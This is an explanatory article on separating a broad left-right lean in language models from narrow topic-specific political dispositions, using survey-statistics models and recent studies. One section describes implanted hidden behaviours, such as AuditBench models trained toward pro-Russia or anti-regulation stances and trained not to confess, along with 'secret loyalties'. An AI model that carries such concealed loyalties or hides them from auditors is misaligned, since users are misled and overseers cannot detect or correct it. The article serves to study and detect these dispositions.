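# Separating a general value tilt from narrow dispositions in language models

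## What a general tilt and a narrow disposition are

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has learned from an enormous body of text to continue a piece of writing. When a model is asked whether the state should tax the rich more heavily, or whether courts should hand out longer sentences, its answers often favor one side. Researchers have tested models on such questions for several years, mostly with questionnaires meant for voters, and they usually report that the answers lean left.

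Studies of general tilt tend to report a single number per model. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) is a typical example. It labels 89 political statements as left or right and collects responses from eleven models. For each side's statements, it takes the share a model agreed with and subtracts the share it disagreed with. It then subtracts the left result from the right result and halves the difference, which gives a score from -1 (fully left) to 1 (fully right). The paper scores economic and cultural statements separately, but within either group a model that leans mildly on every issue can get the same score as one that leans strongly on a single issue.

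Psychologists who build tests face the same problem with people, and two of their tools look suited to it. The bifactor model separates answers into one factor that all items share and further factors for single topics. Differential item functioning analysis identifies items that people from two groups answer differently despite having the same overall level of the trait being measured.

### Two models with the same average

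A questionnaire might have 40 statements on eight topics, five per topic, each answered "agree" or "disagree". Each statement is an *item*, meaning one question or prompt whose answer is scored. Here, answers are scored only for political direction; the liberal answer is "agree" on some items and "disagree" on others. A *respondent* is whatever supplies one row of answers, such as a person or a model. Whether a single run of a model, which involves some randomness, counts as a separate respondent is disputed.

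Model A gives the liberal answer 70% of the time on every item. Model B gives it 80% of the time on 35 items and never on the other five, which all cover one topic.

| | Seven topics (35 items) | Remaining topic (5 items) | All 40 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Model B | 80% | 0% | 70% |

Over the whole questionnaire, A and B each give 28 liberal answers on average (0.7 × 40 for A and 0.8 × 35 for B).

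Political scientists have drawn the same distinction in people. *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation* (Broockman, 2015) compares a voter who holds one extreme liberal view and one extreme conservative view with a legislator who holds two mildly conservative ones. A scale built from their answers rates the voter as a moderate and the legislator as an extremist. Broockman argues that such scales measure how consistently a person takes the same side across issues, and give little information about the person's view on any one issue.

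The variance of a model's answers does not separate a general tilt from a narrow disposition either. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) code each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as -1, and use the variance of a respondent's answers to gauge inconsistency. When those are the only two values, the variance is one minus the square of the mean. A run with 28 liberal answers out of 40 therefore has a mean of -0.4 and a variance of 0.84, however the liberal answers are distributed across topics. A breakdown by topic does separate the two. Aldahoul and colleagues broke down the answers of 43 models this way and found that moderate totals were often the sum of strongly partisan positions that cancelled out.

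A *general tilt* is a lean that shows in a model's answers across most topics, in proportion to how political each item is. A *topic deviation* is a stable departure, on one topic, from what the model's general tilt predicts. Model A has a general tilt and no topic deviation. Model B has a stronger tilt and a very large deviation, because it answers liberally 80% of the time elsewhere and its tilt predicts the same on this topic. If B's five answers flipped from run to run, or with small changes of wording, they would show instability rather than a topic deviation.

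### Where an implant fits in

An *implant* is a narrow disposition that someone deliberately trained into a model. The term describes how the model acquired the disposition, whereas *tilt* and *deviation* describe only the model's answers.

For an idea of what implants look like in practice, take the collection that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made for people who want to practise finding them. They started from an ordinary open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and trained it to show one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions learned from thousands of sample conversations, others from 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour. A further round of training taught the models not to confess. With two ways of implanting each behaviour and two ways of training against confession, that made 56 models. One of the 14 behaviours is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical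 interests in policy discussions; another is scepticism about AI regulation that appears when the talk turns to specific legislation. (The list also includes constant flattery of the user, which is deliberate but hardly narrow.)

A model's answers alone don't show how a disposition arose. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI describes how its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. No failing evaluation revealed the habit. One personality setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, and the cause was a reward meant to encourage a playful style, which also favoured creature words. So a narrow disposition can arise without anyone intending it. The cause is less clear in a political case. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tests nine models on 24 issues and finds that DeepSeek's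 output consistently supports the Chinese government where the other models mostly take the opposite stance. This may reflect where the company developed the model, or it may reflect a deliberate decision, and the answers would look the same either way.

Deliberate one-topic behaviour can also come from the prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation, rather than from an implant. In May 2025, without being retrained, the chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

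Narrow training can also have broader effects than intended. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on 200 dry, factually defensible, right-leaning answers to economics questions. The model then moved right on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, by an average of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Left-leaning answers to the same questions moved it about as far left. Its answers to questions with no political content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. Someone who tries to change a model's views on economics alone may therefore give it a general tilt, and a search for topic deviations could find almost none.

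### Why an evaluator wants to tell them apart

A general tilt probably has diffuse causes. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open model families and found between 1.66 and 6.29 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Across eight policy issues, the models' stances correlated strongly with those in the data (0.88), and in most cases the match was already present in the base model, before assistant training. Aldahoul and colleagues attribute the tilt mainly to assistant training. In the three families they compared, the base versions were mostly near the political centre and the assistant versions near strong Democrats.

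The two findings are more compatible than they seem. A correlation doesn't measure size, so if assistant training doubled the strength of every stance, the correlation would still be 0.88. The most lopsided dataset that Ceron and colleagues found, at about six to one, was also one for this kind of training. On both accounts, the tilt can arise without anyone intending it. A topic deviation is more likely to have a particular cause that an investigator could find, such as one reward, one batch of data, or one person with an agenda.

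Researchers have not settled how much harm a general tilt does. Aldahoul and colleagues had voters discuss a policy issue with a model, and they detected no persuasive effect when the model had not been told to argue a side. Explicitly telling it to argue one side shifted attitudes by more than ten percentage points relative to the uninstructed model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, rank the ways an attacker might subvert a model. They consider systematic ideological bias the least concerning because standard evaluations catch it fairly easily, though they add that a biased model in very wide use could still be quite harmful. They rank secret loyalties as the most concerning. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarizes work by Kwon and colleagues, defines these as cases where someone has intentionally caused a model to advance a specific actor's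 interests without disclosing it.

A political implant on one topic is hard to place in that ranking. It resembles ideological bias, but the reason for ranking bias low does not apply to it. Five items on the 40-item questionnaire can move the average by at most 12.5 points. Model B's deviation moved it by ten points, from 80% to 70%, which made the model look more moderate.

The remedies also differ. OpenAI addressed its model's goblin references by removing the reward and filtering creature words out of the training data. No such targeted fix exists for a broad lean. Graham and colleagues tried mixing generic assistant data, one to one, into their slanted economics sets. The left-trained model kept about half of its shift and still leaned measurably in all ten areas they tested, while the right-trained model still leaned measurably in only two.

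There is some evidence of this difference inside the models too. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained left-leaning and right-leaning versions of four models on each of six topics, then looked for neurons whose activity differed between the versions. It called neurons that differed on all six topics general and the rest topic-specific. That rule would produce two groups in almost any network, so the follow-up experiment is stronger evidence. Copying the activity of the general neurons from a right-leaning version into the original model moved its answers rightward across topics, while copying that of the topic-specific ones moved mainly the topic in question. Freezing the general neurons during training reduced the spillover to other topics by only about 20%, but this suggests that a fix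 aimed at one kind of pattern may leave the other alone. For example, if a developer who knew only B's 70% nudged the whole model toward the centre, the 35 ordinary items would move and the five odd ones would not.

### Tilt as a pattern of answers

None of this requires a model to believe anything. Aldahoul and colleagues use "ideology" as shorthand for relatively stable patterns of expressed positions, much as political scientists place legislators by their votes without claiming to know what the legislators believe. Faulborn and colleagues set a stricter requirement, but it still concerns only the pattern of expressed positions. Following an older tradition in political science, they define ideology as a coherent and lasting set of ideas. They also tested their models on reversed versions of the statements, and a model that agrees with both a statement and its opposite cannot be placed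 on their scale.

Tilt also does not measure distance from a true neutral point. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no such point exists, because moderate views are themselves a political position and even declining to take a side favours the stronger side. In the worked example, a score of 50% is not necessarily neutral, because the score depends on how the items were written. The same model would score lower if the liberal options were more radical. Barmettler (2026) reports a real case in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, which tested 66 models on two Swiss instruments. The models looked left-leaning on an abstract policy questionnaire but agreed most with centrist parties on actual referenda.

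### The item response curve

Ideology in this sense is a *latent trait*, an unobserved quantity that one infers from a pattern of answers. Item response theory, the part of psychometrics that both tools draw on, ties the trait to the answers with a curve. Its two-parameter version is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(-a(θ - b)))

Here P is the probability that a respondent gives the liberal answer to an item, and θ (theta) is the respondent's position on the trait, with higher values more liberal. The item's location, b, is the value of θ at which both answers are equally likely. Its discrimination, a, determines how steeply P rises as θ passes b.

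For an item with a = 1 and b = 0 and a respondent at θ = 1.39, a(θ - b) is 1.39, exp(-1.39) is about 0.25, and P = 1/1.25 = 0.80. These are the values for Model B on each of its 35 ordinary items. If a is 2, as for a sharply political item, the same respondent gives the liberal answer 94% of the time. If a is 0.2, as for an item that has little to do with politics, the figure is 57%. The phrase "in proportion to how political each item is" refers to this dependence on a.

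A *factor* is a latent trait that statisticians infer from correlations between answers. If respondents who answer one item liberally also tend to answer certain others liberally, a common factor can explain the pattern. An item's *loading* is how strongly its answers move with the factor, which the parameter *a* represents in the curve above. Statisticians estimate loadings from differences between respondents, so they could not estimate any if all models gave identical answers, however political the questions were.

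A single θ fits Model B poorly. If all 40 items have a = 1 and b = 0, the best-fitting θ depends only on the number of liberal answers, so A and B both get about 0.85, and the curve predicts 70% for every item. That is right for A, but for B it is ten percentage points too low on 35 items and 70 points too high on the other five. B's deviation on those five items lowers the estimate of its general tilt, which is needed to measure the deviation.

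A method therefore has to work out how much of a pattern is general, and then whether what is left over is unusual. Luck is a poor explanation in B's case, since a respondent with an 80% chance of a liberal answer on each item would give five conservative answers in a row only about three times in ten thousand. But ordinary models are also uneven across topics, so an 80-point gap on one topic is hard to interpret without knowing how large such gaps get in models that nobody has tampered with.

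## Splitting answers into ideology, stable deviations and instability

*Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) divides the variation in Americans' survey answers on policy into three parts: variation explained by a person's general ideology, variation specific to the person and the issue that remains stable when the question is asked again, and variation that changes each time the question is asked. The second part is the human counterpart of a topic deviation in a language model.

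Political scientists had argued since the 1960s over whether most citizens hold real views on policy and whether those views line up from left to right. They often treated these as yes-or-no questions. Splitting answers into ideology, stable deviations and instability lets researchers estimate how much each contributes.

### The three terms

Lauderdale and colleagues write the answer of person i to question j on occasion t as

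Y*_ijt = b_j θ_i + ν_ij + ε_ijt

Y* is a continuous quantity underlying the answer, and cutpoints along it determine which option the person picks. The term b_j θ_i is ideology, the person's position θ times the question's loading b. (In the item response curve, b was an item's location; here it corresponds to a in that curve.) The term ν_ij (nu) is a stable deviation specific to this person and question. The term ε_ijt (epsilon) is instability, which takes a new value on every occasion and covers slips, guesses and whatever happened to be on the person's mind.

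Model B, with its one odd topic, would have a fairly high θ and a strongly negative ν on that topic's five items.

On a single occasion, ν and ε appear only as a sum. Someone who is liberal on everything else but opposes gun control may hold a settled view or may have ticked the wrong box. Asking again helps because ν stays the same and ε does not. Lauderdale and colleagues assume that the three terms are independent, and they give θ a variance of 1. If w_j² is the variance of ν across people and s_j² is the variance of ε, then:

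- the variance of the answers to question j is b_j² + w_j² + s_j²
- the covariance between people's answers to question j on two occasions is b_j² + w_j²
- the covariance between their answers to questions j and k is b_j b_k

With three or more questions, the covariances between different questions (how far their answers vary together) give the loadings b_j. Subtracting b_j² from the covariance between answers to the same question on different occasions gives w_j², the variance due to stable deviations. The rest of the variance in answers to that question is s_j², which is due to instability. A researcher who asks each question only once has no covariance between occasions and can estimate only the sum w_j² + s_j².

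### How the variation divides in people

The data came from Broockman, who surveyed 1,137 Americans in January 2014 and 513 of them again in late February. The survey had 13 policy questions on subjects such as taxes, Medicare, guns and abortion. The middle option for each question was current policy, and the options grew more extreme on either side.

The table shows the average split and several variations that Lauderdale and colleagues tried. Where they gave no figure for a part, the table shows the approximate remainder.

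| Analysis | Ideology | Stable deviations | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 14% | 42% | 45% |
| Two ideological dimensions | 24% | 31% | 45% |
| No term for stable deviations | 18% | none | 82% |
| People with high political knowledge | 23% | 39% | 38% |
| People with low political knowledge | 12% | 37% | 51% |

The main analysis assumed only weakly that the three shares were equal, so the small share for ideology comes from the data. About three quarters of the stable variation in people's views was unrelated to a single left-right scale. Among the issues, views on Medicare were the most ideological. Views on immigration were stable but hard to predict from a person's other views, and views on unions were neither ideological nor stable.

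Stable deviations make up 42% of the variation. Dropping the term for them moves only about four points of that to ideology, raising its share from 14% to 18%, and the rest is counted as noise. An evaluator who fits only a general tilt and random error to a set of language models could likewise mistake a little of each stable deviation for tilt and most of it for noise.

Adding a second ideological dimension, by contrast, moves ten points from stable deviations to ideology and leaves instability unchanged. What counts as a deviation therefore depends on how many general dimensions the analysis includes. For example, if many language models lean left on economics and right on immigration, a one-dimensional analysis would show a topic deviation in each of them, while a two-dimensional analysis might show none.

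The population matters even more. Broockman also surveyed state legislators, though only once. On the questions that both groups answered, ideology explained 55% of the variation among legislators and 15% among citizens. The standard deviation that ideology leaves unexplained is therefore about 0.67 of the total for legislators and 0.92 for citizens, so a departure of a given size, relative to the total spread, would stand out about 1.4 times as much in a legislator as in a citizen. Implants would likewise be easier to find in language models if the models resemble legislators in this respect than if they resemble citizens.

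Coarser scoring also changes the split. When Lauderdale and colleagues merged the options on each side of current policy into one, the ideology share rose to 20% and the instability share fell by the same amount. People's answers were more stable on which way policy should move than on how far. This is a reason to score direction first and strength separately in language models.

In *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice*, the same three researchers, Vivyan, Lauderdale and Hanretty (2025), later asked whether stable deviations matter outside a questionnaire. They use British panel data to compare three accounts of voters: that ideology organizes their opinions, that they mostly lack meaningful opinions, and that they hold meaningful opinions in unusual combinations. They find some truth in each, and that the unusual combinations are widespread and significantly shape political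 choices. An evaluator could look for similar evidence in a language model. If a deviation on a questionnaire also appears when the model drafts a speech or summarizes the news on that topic, it is less likely to be a quirk of the questionnaire.

### Adjusting a position issue by issue

Lauderdale and colleagues wanted to know how large deviations are across a population, and did not try to identify any one person's. They also had roughly one question per issue, so ν mixes a person's view on the issue with their reaction to that particular question. In voting records, by contrast, a lawmaker votes on many bills about the same issue but only once on each bill.

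Gerrish and Blei (2012), in *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model*, analyzed 1.2 million votes in the US Congress from 1999 to 2010. They started from the ideal point model, which political scientists use to place lawmakers on a line. In this model, lawmaker u votes yes on bill d with probability σ(x_u a_d + b_d), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(-s)). This is the item response curve in different notation, where x_u is the lawmaker's position, a_d is the bill's discrimination and b_d is its general popularity.

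The model got 98% of votes right for the House of 2009–2010, but only 80.0% for Ron Paul, a Texas Republican, and 83.3% for Baron Hill, an Indiana Democrat. Both men departed from their parties on particular issues rather than at random. Paul consistently opposed American involvement in foreign wars, unlike most Republicans. Hill supported gun rights, opposed adoption by same-sex couples and was wary of government-run health care. A single position makes both look like moderate members of their parties, much as a single θ understates Model B's tilt.

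Gerrish and Blei therefore let each lawmaker's position shift with the issue:

P(yes) = σ((x_u + z_u·θ_d) a_d + b_d)

Here θ_d is a list of proportions, not a trait. It describes how far bill d concerns each of 74 issues, and Gerrish and Blei estimated it from the bill's text with the help of official subject labels. The list z_u holds the lawmaker's adjustment on each issue, and the product z_u·θ_d weights those adjustments by the bill's content. On a questionnaire where each item belongs to only one topic, the formula for the respondent's position on topic k simplifies to x_u + z_uk.

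The issue-adjusted model puts the adjustment inside the bracket that a_d multiplies, whereas Lauderdale and colleagues add ν separately. Suppose ordinary models barely differ on an item, so its estimated discrimination is only 0.2. Lowering a model at x = 1.39 to a 5% chance of the liberal answer then takes an adjustment of about -16, compared with about -4.3 on an item with a discrimination of 1. This makes the issue-adjusted model awkward for an implant on a topic that doesn't normally divide left from right.

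### Sparsity as an assumption

With an adjustment for every issue, many combinations of x and z fit the votes equally well. For example, adding 1 to a lawmaker's general position x and subtracting 1 from every adjustment z changes no prediction. To choose among these combinations, Gerrish and Blei assumed that a lawmaker diverges on only a handful of issues. They expressed this as a Laplace prior, a starting assumption that gives an adjustment z a probability density proportional to exp(-λ|z|), so larger adjustments are less probable. Under this prior, the most probable value of an adjustment is exactly zero unless the votes on that issue support a shift strongly enough to outweigh λ. Gerrish and Blei averaged over the plausible values instead of taking the most probable one, which leaves most adjustments near zero rather than exactly zero.

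The choice of prior also affects the estimate of general tilt. Suppose there are enough items to determine Model B's position on each topic, and it is 1.39 on seven topics and -3 on the eighth (a 5% chance of a liberal answer). A Laplace prior favours the smallest total of absolute adjustments, which puts the general position at the median, 1.39, with no adjustment on seven topics and -4.39 on the eighth. A normal prior favours the smallest total of squared adjustments, which puts the general position near the mean, 0.84. Model B then appears to have a weaker tilt, a deviation of -3.84 on the eighth topic, and small liberal deviations of 0.55 on the other seven.

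A sparse prior thus suits an evaluator who expects one implanted disposition in an otherwise even model. Sparsity is still an assumption, and Lauderdale and colleagues make the opposite one, that every person deviates to some degree on every question. Even in Congress, sparsity held only for some issues. On procedural matters, such as when the House should adjourn, Democrats systematically moved left and Republicans moved right. If ordinary language models are moderately uneven on most topics, a sparse prior will shrink many real deviations towards zero and make the few that remain look more exceptional than they are.

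### Checking that the adjustments are not noise

Seventy-four extra numbers per lawmaker will improve the fit to almost any voting record. Gerrish and Blei therefore hid a sixth of the votes at a time, fitted the model to the others and measured how much probability it gave to the hidden ones. The adjusted model did better in nearly every Congress, though by very little. In the House of 2005–2006, the average log-likelihood rose from -0.120 to -0.118, which means that the typical probability given to the actual vote went from 88.7% to 88.9%. A small average gain is what one would expect if most lawmakers follow their party on most issues. For Paul, whose record had motivated the work, adjustments raised the share of votes the model fitted correctly from 83.8% to 87.9%. (This baseline is higher than the 80.0% that the paper gives for Paul elsewhere, and these votes were not hidden ones.)

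They also shuffled the issue descriptions among the bills, so that a bill about health might carry the description of one about defence. This kept the added parameters but removed the information about each bill's content. In the Senate of 2005–2006, the log-likelihood was -0.188 with the correct descriptions, -0.189 with no issue adjustments and -0.203 with shuffled descriptions. The gain therefore came from the content of the bills rather than the added parameters.

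The strength of the prior, λ, also mattered. With λ at 0.1 or lower, the adjusted model fit noise and predicted hidden House votes worse than the plain model did. Values from 1 to 10 worked best for these votes. The adjustments clearly need some restraint, but varying λ doesn't test whether a Laplace prior is better than a normal one.

To judge individual lawmakers, Gerrish and Blei first removed the part of each adjustment that a lawmaker's general position predicts. For example, a typical Republican moves further right on taxation, so that shift is not specific to any one lawmaker. They then compared what was left with the results of 20 shuffles, and counted an adjustment as significant only if it was larger than all 20. An adjustment passes by chance about once in 21 tries, so with 74 issues, about three or four of a lawmaker's adjustments would pass even if none were real. The same problem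 arises in any significance test for a single model.

Donald Young, an Alaska Republican, had an unremarkable general position but regularly voted against naming post offices and other landmarks, which nearly everyone else supported. His general score did not predict these votes. This pattern is probably the closest thing in the congressional data to a narrow implant, and the method detected it because the House votes on such names so often.

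### Repeating questions to a language model

No study appears to have applied the full three-way split to language models' political answers, though the data would be easier to collect from models than from people. A survey company has to find its respondents again weeks later, and they may remember their earlier answers. A language model can answer the same question a hundred times in an afternoon, each time without access to its previous answers.

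A language model's opinions can't drift between rounds of questions if the model stays the same. Lauderdale and colleagues had only two survey waves, so they could not tell instability from real changes of mind. They suggest that with more waves, real change would show as answers that are more alike in neighbouring waves than in distant ones. The same check could detect unannounced updates to language models that companies run on their own servers.

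In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) asked eight models 42 questions about human nature, knowledge and the world, ten times each. On average, two runs of the same model differed on 13% of the questions, and runs of two different models differed on 22%. Runs of Claude Opus 5 differed from each other on only 5% of the questions, but runs of DeepSeek V4 Flash differed on 21%, nearly as many as the average between models, so a single run of that model is weak evidence of a stable deviation.

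*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) offers a closer statistical parallel, though it measures the usefulness of responses rather than their politics. Nine models answered 497 prompts five times each. The prompt accounted for 44% of the variance, since some prompts get better responses from every model. Of the remainder, about 13% came from general differences between models, 43% from stable differences on particular prompts and 44% from run-to-run variation. The similarity to 14, 42 and 45 is a coincidence, but the figures can be used to calculate how much repeated runs improve measurement. The average of R runs measures a model's deviation on a prompt with reliability w² / (w² + s²/R), where w² is the variance from stable differences on particular prompts and s² is the run-to-run variance. Here the reliability is 0.49 for one run, 0.83 for five and 0.95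 for twenty.

### Runs, wordings and formats

Those repeats all use one fixed prompt, and a model that answers consistently under one prompt can still change its answers when the prompt changes slightly. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked twelve models ten questions from an international values survey. They measured variation across repeated runs separately from variation across 30 versions of the instructions around each question, which differed in tone and in the kind of person the model was told to answer as. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on deterministic settings, gave identical answers when a prompt was repeated. But when asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, it gave a different answer from the original under 25 of the 29 other versions of the instructions.

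For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad added the two kinds of noise and divided the sum by the spread between models. The total noise was larger than the spread in 49 of 117 cases. Their ratio comes closest to the three-way split for language models, but the spread between models combines general tilt with stable deviations, so the ratio only separates stable differences from unstable ones.

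Perfect repetition can also be an artefact of the settings. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most probable next token. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that this hides variation that random sampling would reveal. A model split 51 to 49 between "agree" and "disagree" would give the same answer every time and look as settled as one split 99 to 1.

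Messing also explains why more runs can't make up for a lack of wordings. If an item's wording contributes a variance of 0.20 and each run contributes 0.25, a hundred runs of one wording leave an error variance of 0.20 + 0.25/100, or about 0.20. Twenty wordings with five runs each leave 0.20/20 + 0.25/100, or about 0.013, for the same number of calls. A hundred wordings with one run each would reduce it further, to 0.0045, but would not show how much of the variation came from wording and how much from chance. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in their tests for *Brittlebench*, which used a single run per prompt.

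Different kinds of changes to a prompt also have different effects. On multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, Romanou and colleagues found that typos and similar damage to words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by up to 6.5 percentage points on average, while paraphrases lowered it by only 0.4. For the smallest Llama model they tested, paraphrases caused no average loss, but surrounding the prompt with stray characters lowered accuracy by over 21 points. A model that is stable under paraphrase may therefore be unstable under other changes. Averaging over many items can also hide changes. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues paraphrased an 18-item questionnaire, the models' scale scores barely changed (the correlation was 0.99), but each score averaged at least five items, so flips in opposite directions would cancel out.

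Changes of format need separate treatment because they may alter what an item measures. Choosing between "agree" and "disagree" is a different task from writing a paragraph of advice. If the format never varies, its effects are stable and can be mistaken for opinions. Suppose a model tends to agree with whatever it reads, and "agree" is the liberal answer on all five items about one topic but on only half of the items about other topics. The model will then show a stable liberal deviation on that topic, no matter how often the evaluator repeats or paraphrases the items.

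A fuller equation for language models would therefore combine the two political science models and divide instability further. For model i, item j on topic k, wording v and run r, it could be

Y*_ijvr = b_j θ_i + δ_ik + ν_ij + ω_ijv + ε_ijvr

The term δ (delta) is the topic deviation shared by all items on a topic, which the specific factors of a bifactor model are also meant to capture. The term ν is now a stable quirk on one item, ω (omega) is the effect of one wording, and ε is run-to-run noise. Separating these terms requires several items per topic, several wordings per item and at least two runs per wording. The evaluator could also add a term for format, or fit the equation separately for each format and check whether δ is still present.

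Refusals fit none of these terms. In Nguyen and Ahmad's tests, Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under every version of the instructions. Nguyen and Ahmad left those cases out because counting them as zero variation would have made the model look perfectly stable. But a model that answers freely on seven topics and always refuses on the eighth has consistently departed from its usual behaviour, and an evaluator who drops the refusals will miss this.

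## How political tilt in language models varies by topic

Whether an implanted disposition stands out depends on how much the political tilt of ordinary models already varies by topic. The most detailed evidence comes from Aldahoul and colleagues, who placed 43 models on the same scales as American politicians, judges and voters, and broke the results down by issue.

### Legislators, justices and voters

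The models voted as members of the House of Representatives on 1,221 measures that had reached the floor of Congress since 2007. They ruled as Supreme Court justices on 1,749 cases from 2006 to 2026. They also answered, as voters, 46 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans. Aldahoul and colleagues then combined the models' answers with the human records and estimated positions for both.

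The models' politics appeared to differ depending on the group they were compared with. Among legislators, they covered nearly the whole gap between the two parties on the main left-right dimension and leaned liberal on a second dimension related to civil rights. Among justices, every model was to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy. Among voters, every model fell on the Democratic side, and even the most conservative ones were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

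Individual models' rankings also changed with the task. GLM 5 Turbo was one of the most conservative models when voting on bills and one of the most liberal when answering as a voter. This is probably because the text of a bill or court case rarely makes clear which side is liberal, so the models don't consistently vote for either side. The survey questions are plainly political, so they measure tilt better.

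The study built the voter scale with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of answers that captures the most variation between people. This sum, called the first principal component, explained 32% of the variation in the 46 answers, leaving about two thirds outside the general scale. Lauderdale and colleagues attributed 14% to ideology. The 32% is probably higher in part because the survey asks several similar questions about each issue, and the component captures some of the correlation between them.

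### The tilt by issue

Aldahoul and colleagues also scored each issue separately, on a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican. About half of the models' positions were left of 0, and only about 3% were right of 1. The table below shows averages and standard deviations calculated from the 2022 positions they list for 39 models. They left out four other models for refusals, instability or sensitivity to the order of the answers.

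| Issue | Median voter | Average model | Standard deviation across models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 0.39 | -0.17 | 0.21 | -0.90, 0.49 |
| Government spending | 0.25 | -0.24 | 0.23 | -1.23, 0.24 |
| Climate | 0.14 | -0.10 | 0.23 | -0.65, 0.37 |
| Executive orders | 0.17 | -0.10 | 0.19 | -0.75, 0.11 |
| Gun control | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.33 | -0.28, 1.13 |
| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.45 | -0.46, 1.92 |
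| Police | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.51 | -0.63, 1.45 |
| Abortion | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.54 | -0.69, 1.94 |

On healthcare, 35 of the 39 models were to the left of the average strong Democrat, but on gun control only four were, and the average model was slightly to the right of the median voter. The models also agreed far more on some issues than on others. On healthcare, 32 of them had exactly the same score, whereas on police and abortion the standard deviation of their scores was about half the distance between the two parties' strong supporters.

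Some of this spread comes from having only four to eight questions per issue. Immigration has four, and 33 of the 39 models score exactly 0, 0.50 or 0.94 on it. One different answer can apparently move a model half the distance from strong Democrats to strong Republicans, so a score like this can't distinguish a deviation on the whole topic from a quirk of one question.

Political tilt also varies by topic when models answer questions from ordinary conversations. Aldahoul and colleagues gave five models real political questions that people had asked ChatGPT, and had three further models judge whether each response was liberal, conservative or neutral. Grok 4.1 Fast leaned liberal overall, by seven percentage points. But it leaned conservative by 12.5 points on surveillance and privacy, and by about six points on war and the military, where it was the only model to lean conservative. The evidence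 for any one topic is weak, because six points is only about five of the 90 questions on war and the judges agreed with each other only modestly.

### Two measures of consistency

The survey results only partly support the explanation in the study's abstract, which is that the models appear moderate because their strongly partisan positions offset each other, as they do in many moderate voters. Ten of the 39 models were to the right of strong Republicans on at least one issue, and all ten were also to the left of strong Democrats on another. Most of the other 29 lean liberal, more strongly on some issues than on others. The study also reports that models are about as consistent as strong partisans, who are the least likely of all voters to hold offsetting views.

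That comparison rests on the variance of answers coded +1 and -1, which is one minus the square of their mean. The models' mean variance of 0.60 corresponds to taking the same side on about 82% of questions, and the strong partisans' 0.61 to 81%. The comparison therefore shows that models favor one side about as heavily as strong partisans do, but not whether they are as consistent within each topic.

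The same arithmetic affects two other claims by Aldahoul and colleagues. They describe the models' votes on bills as split roughly evenly between the parties' majority positions, but the median variance there is 0.66, which means a split of 79 to 21. The split is close to even only on court cases, where the median variance is 0.99. They also suggest that assistant training makes a model's positions more coherent, because the variance falls. For Qwen 2.5 7B it fell from 1.00 to 0.63, but it had to fall, because the share of conservative answers dropped from 46% to 20%.

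Their other measure of consistency has the same weakness. They fitted the two-parameter item response model to the answers and took higher precision in a respondent's estimated θ as a sign of inconsistency. In that model, if a respondent answers every item, the estimate and its precision depend only on the sum of the discriminations (*a* values) of the items the respondent answered liberally. Two language models with the same sum get the same precision, even if one is conservative on a single topic and the other is conservative on a few items in every topic. Precision is highest in the middle of the scale, where the questionnaire has the most informative items, so the measure mostly reflects how moderate a respondent is.

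### Instruction tuning as a source of tilt

Instruction tuning turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that answers questions. Aldahoul and colleagues tested how it changes political answers by comparing the base and tuned versions of three models, running each ten times with the answer options in both orders. On the 2022 voter scale, tuning moved Qwen 2.5 left by 3.4 points, Falcon 3 by 2.9 and Llama 3.1 70B by 1.0. All three ended near -2.75, close to the average strong Democrat at -3.06. Llama moved least because its base version was already at -1.73.

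A base model that scores near the centre may be moderate, or its answers may barely depend on the questions. The base version of Mistral Nemo chose "Support" for every item when that option came first and "Oppose" for every item when the order was reversed, so the study dropped it from the comparison. The other three base models gave mostly the same answers under both orders, which suggests their central positions reflect the content of the questions.

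Faulborn and colleagues also found that instruction-tuned models were to the left of their base versions in all three open model families they tested. But the base models were harder to place. Llama 2 7B, for example, came out moderately left-leaning when asked for its opinion on a statement and strongly right-leaning when politely asked to respond to it.

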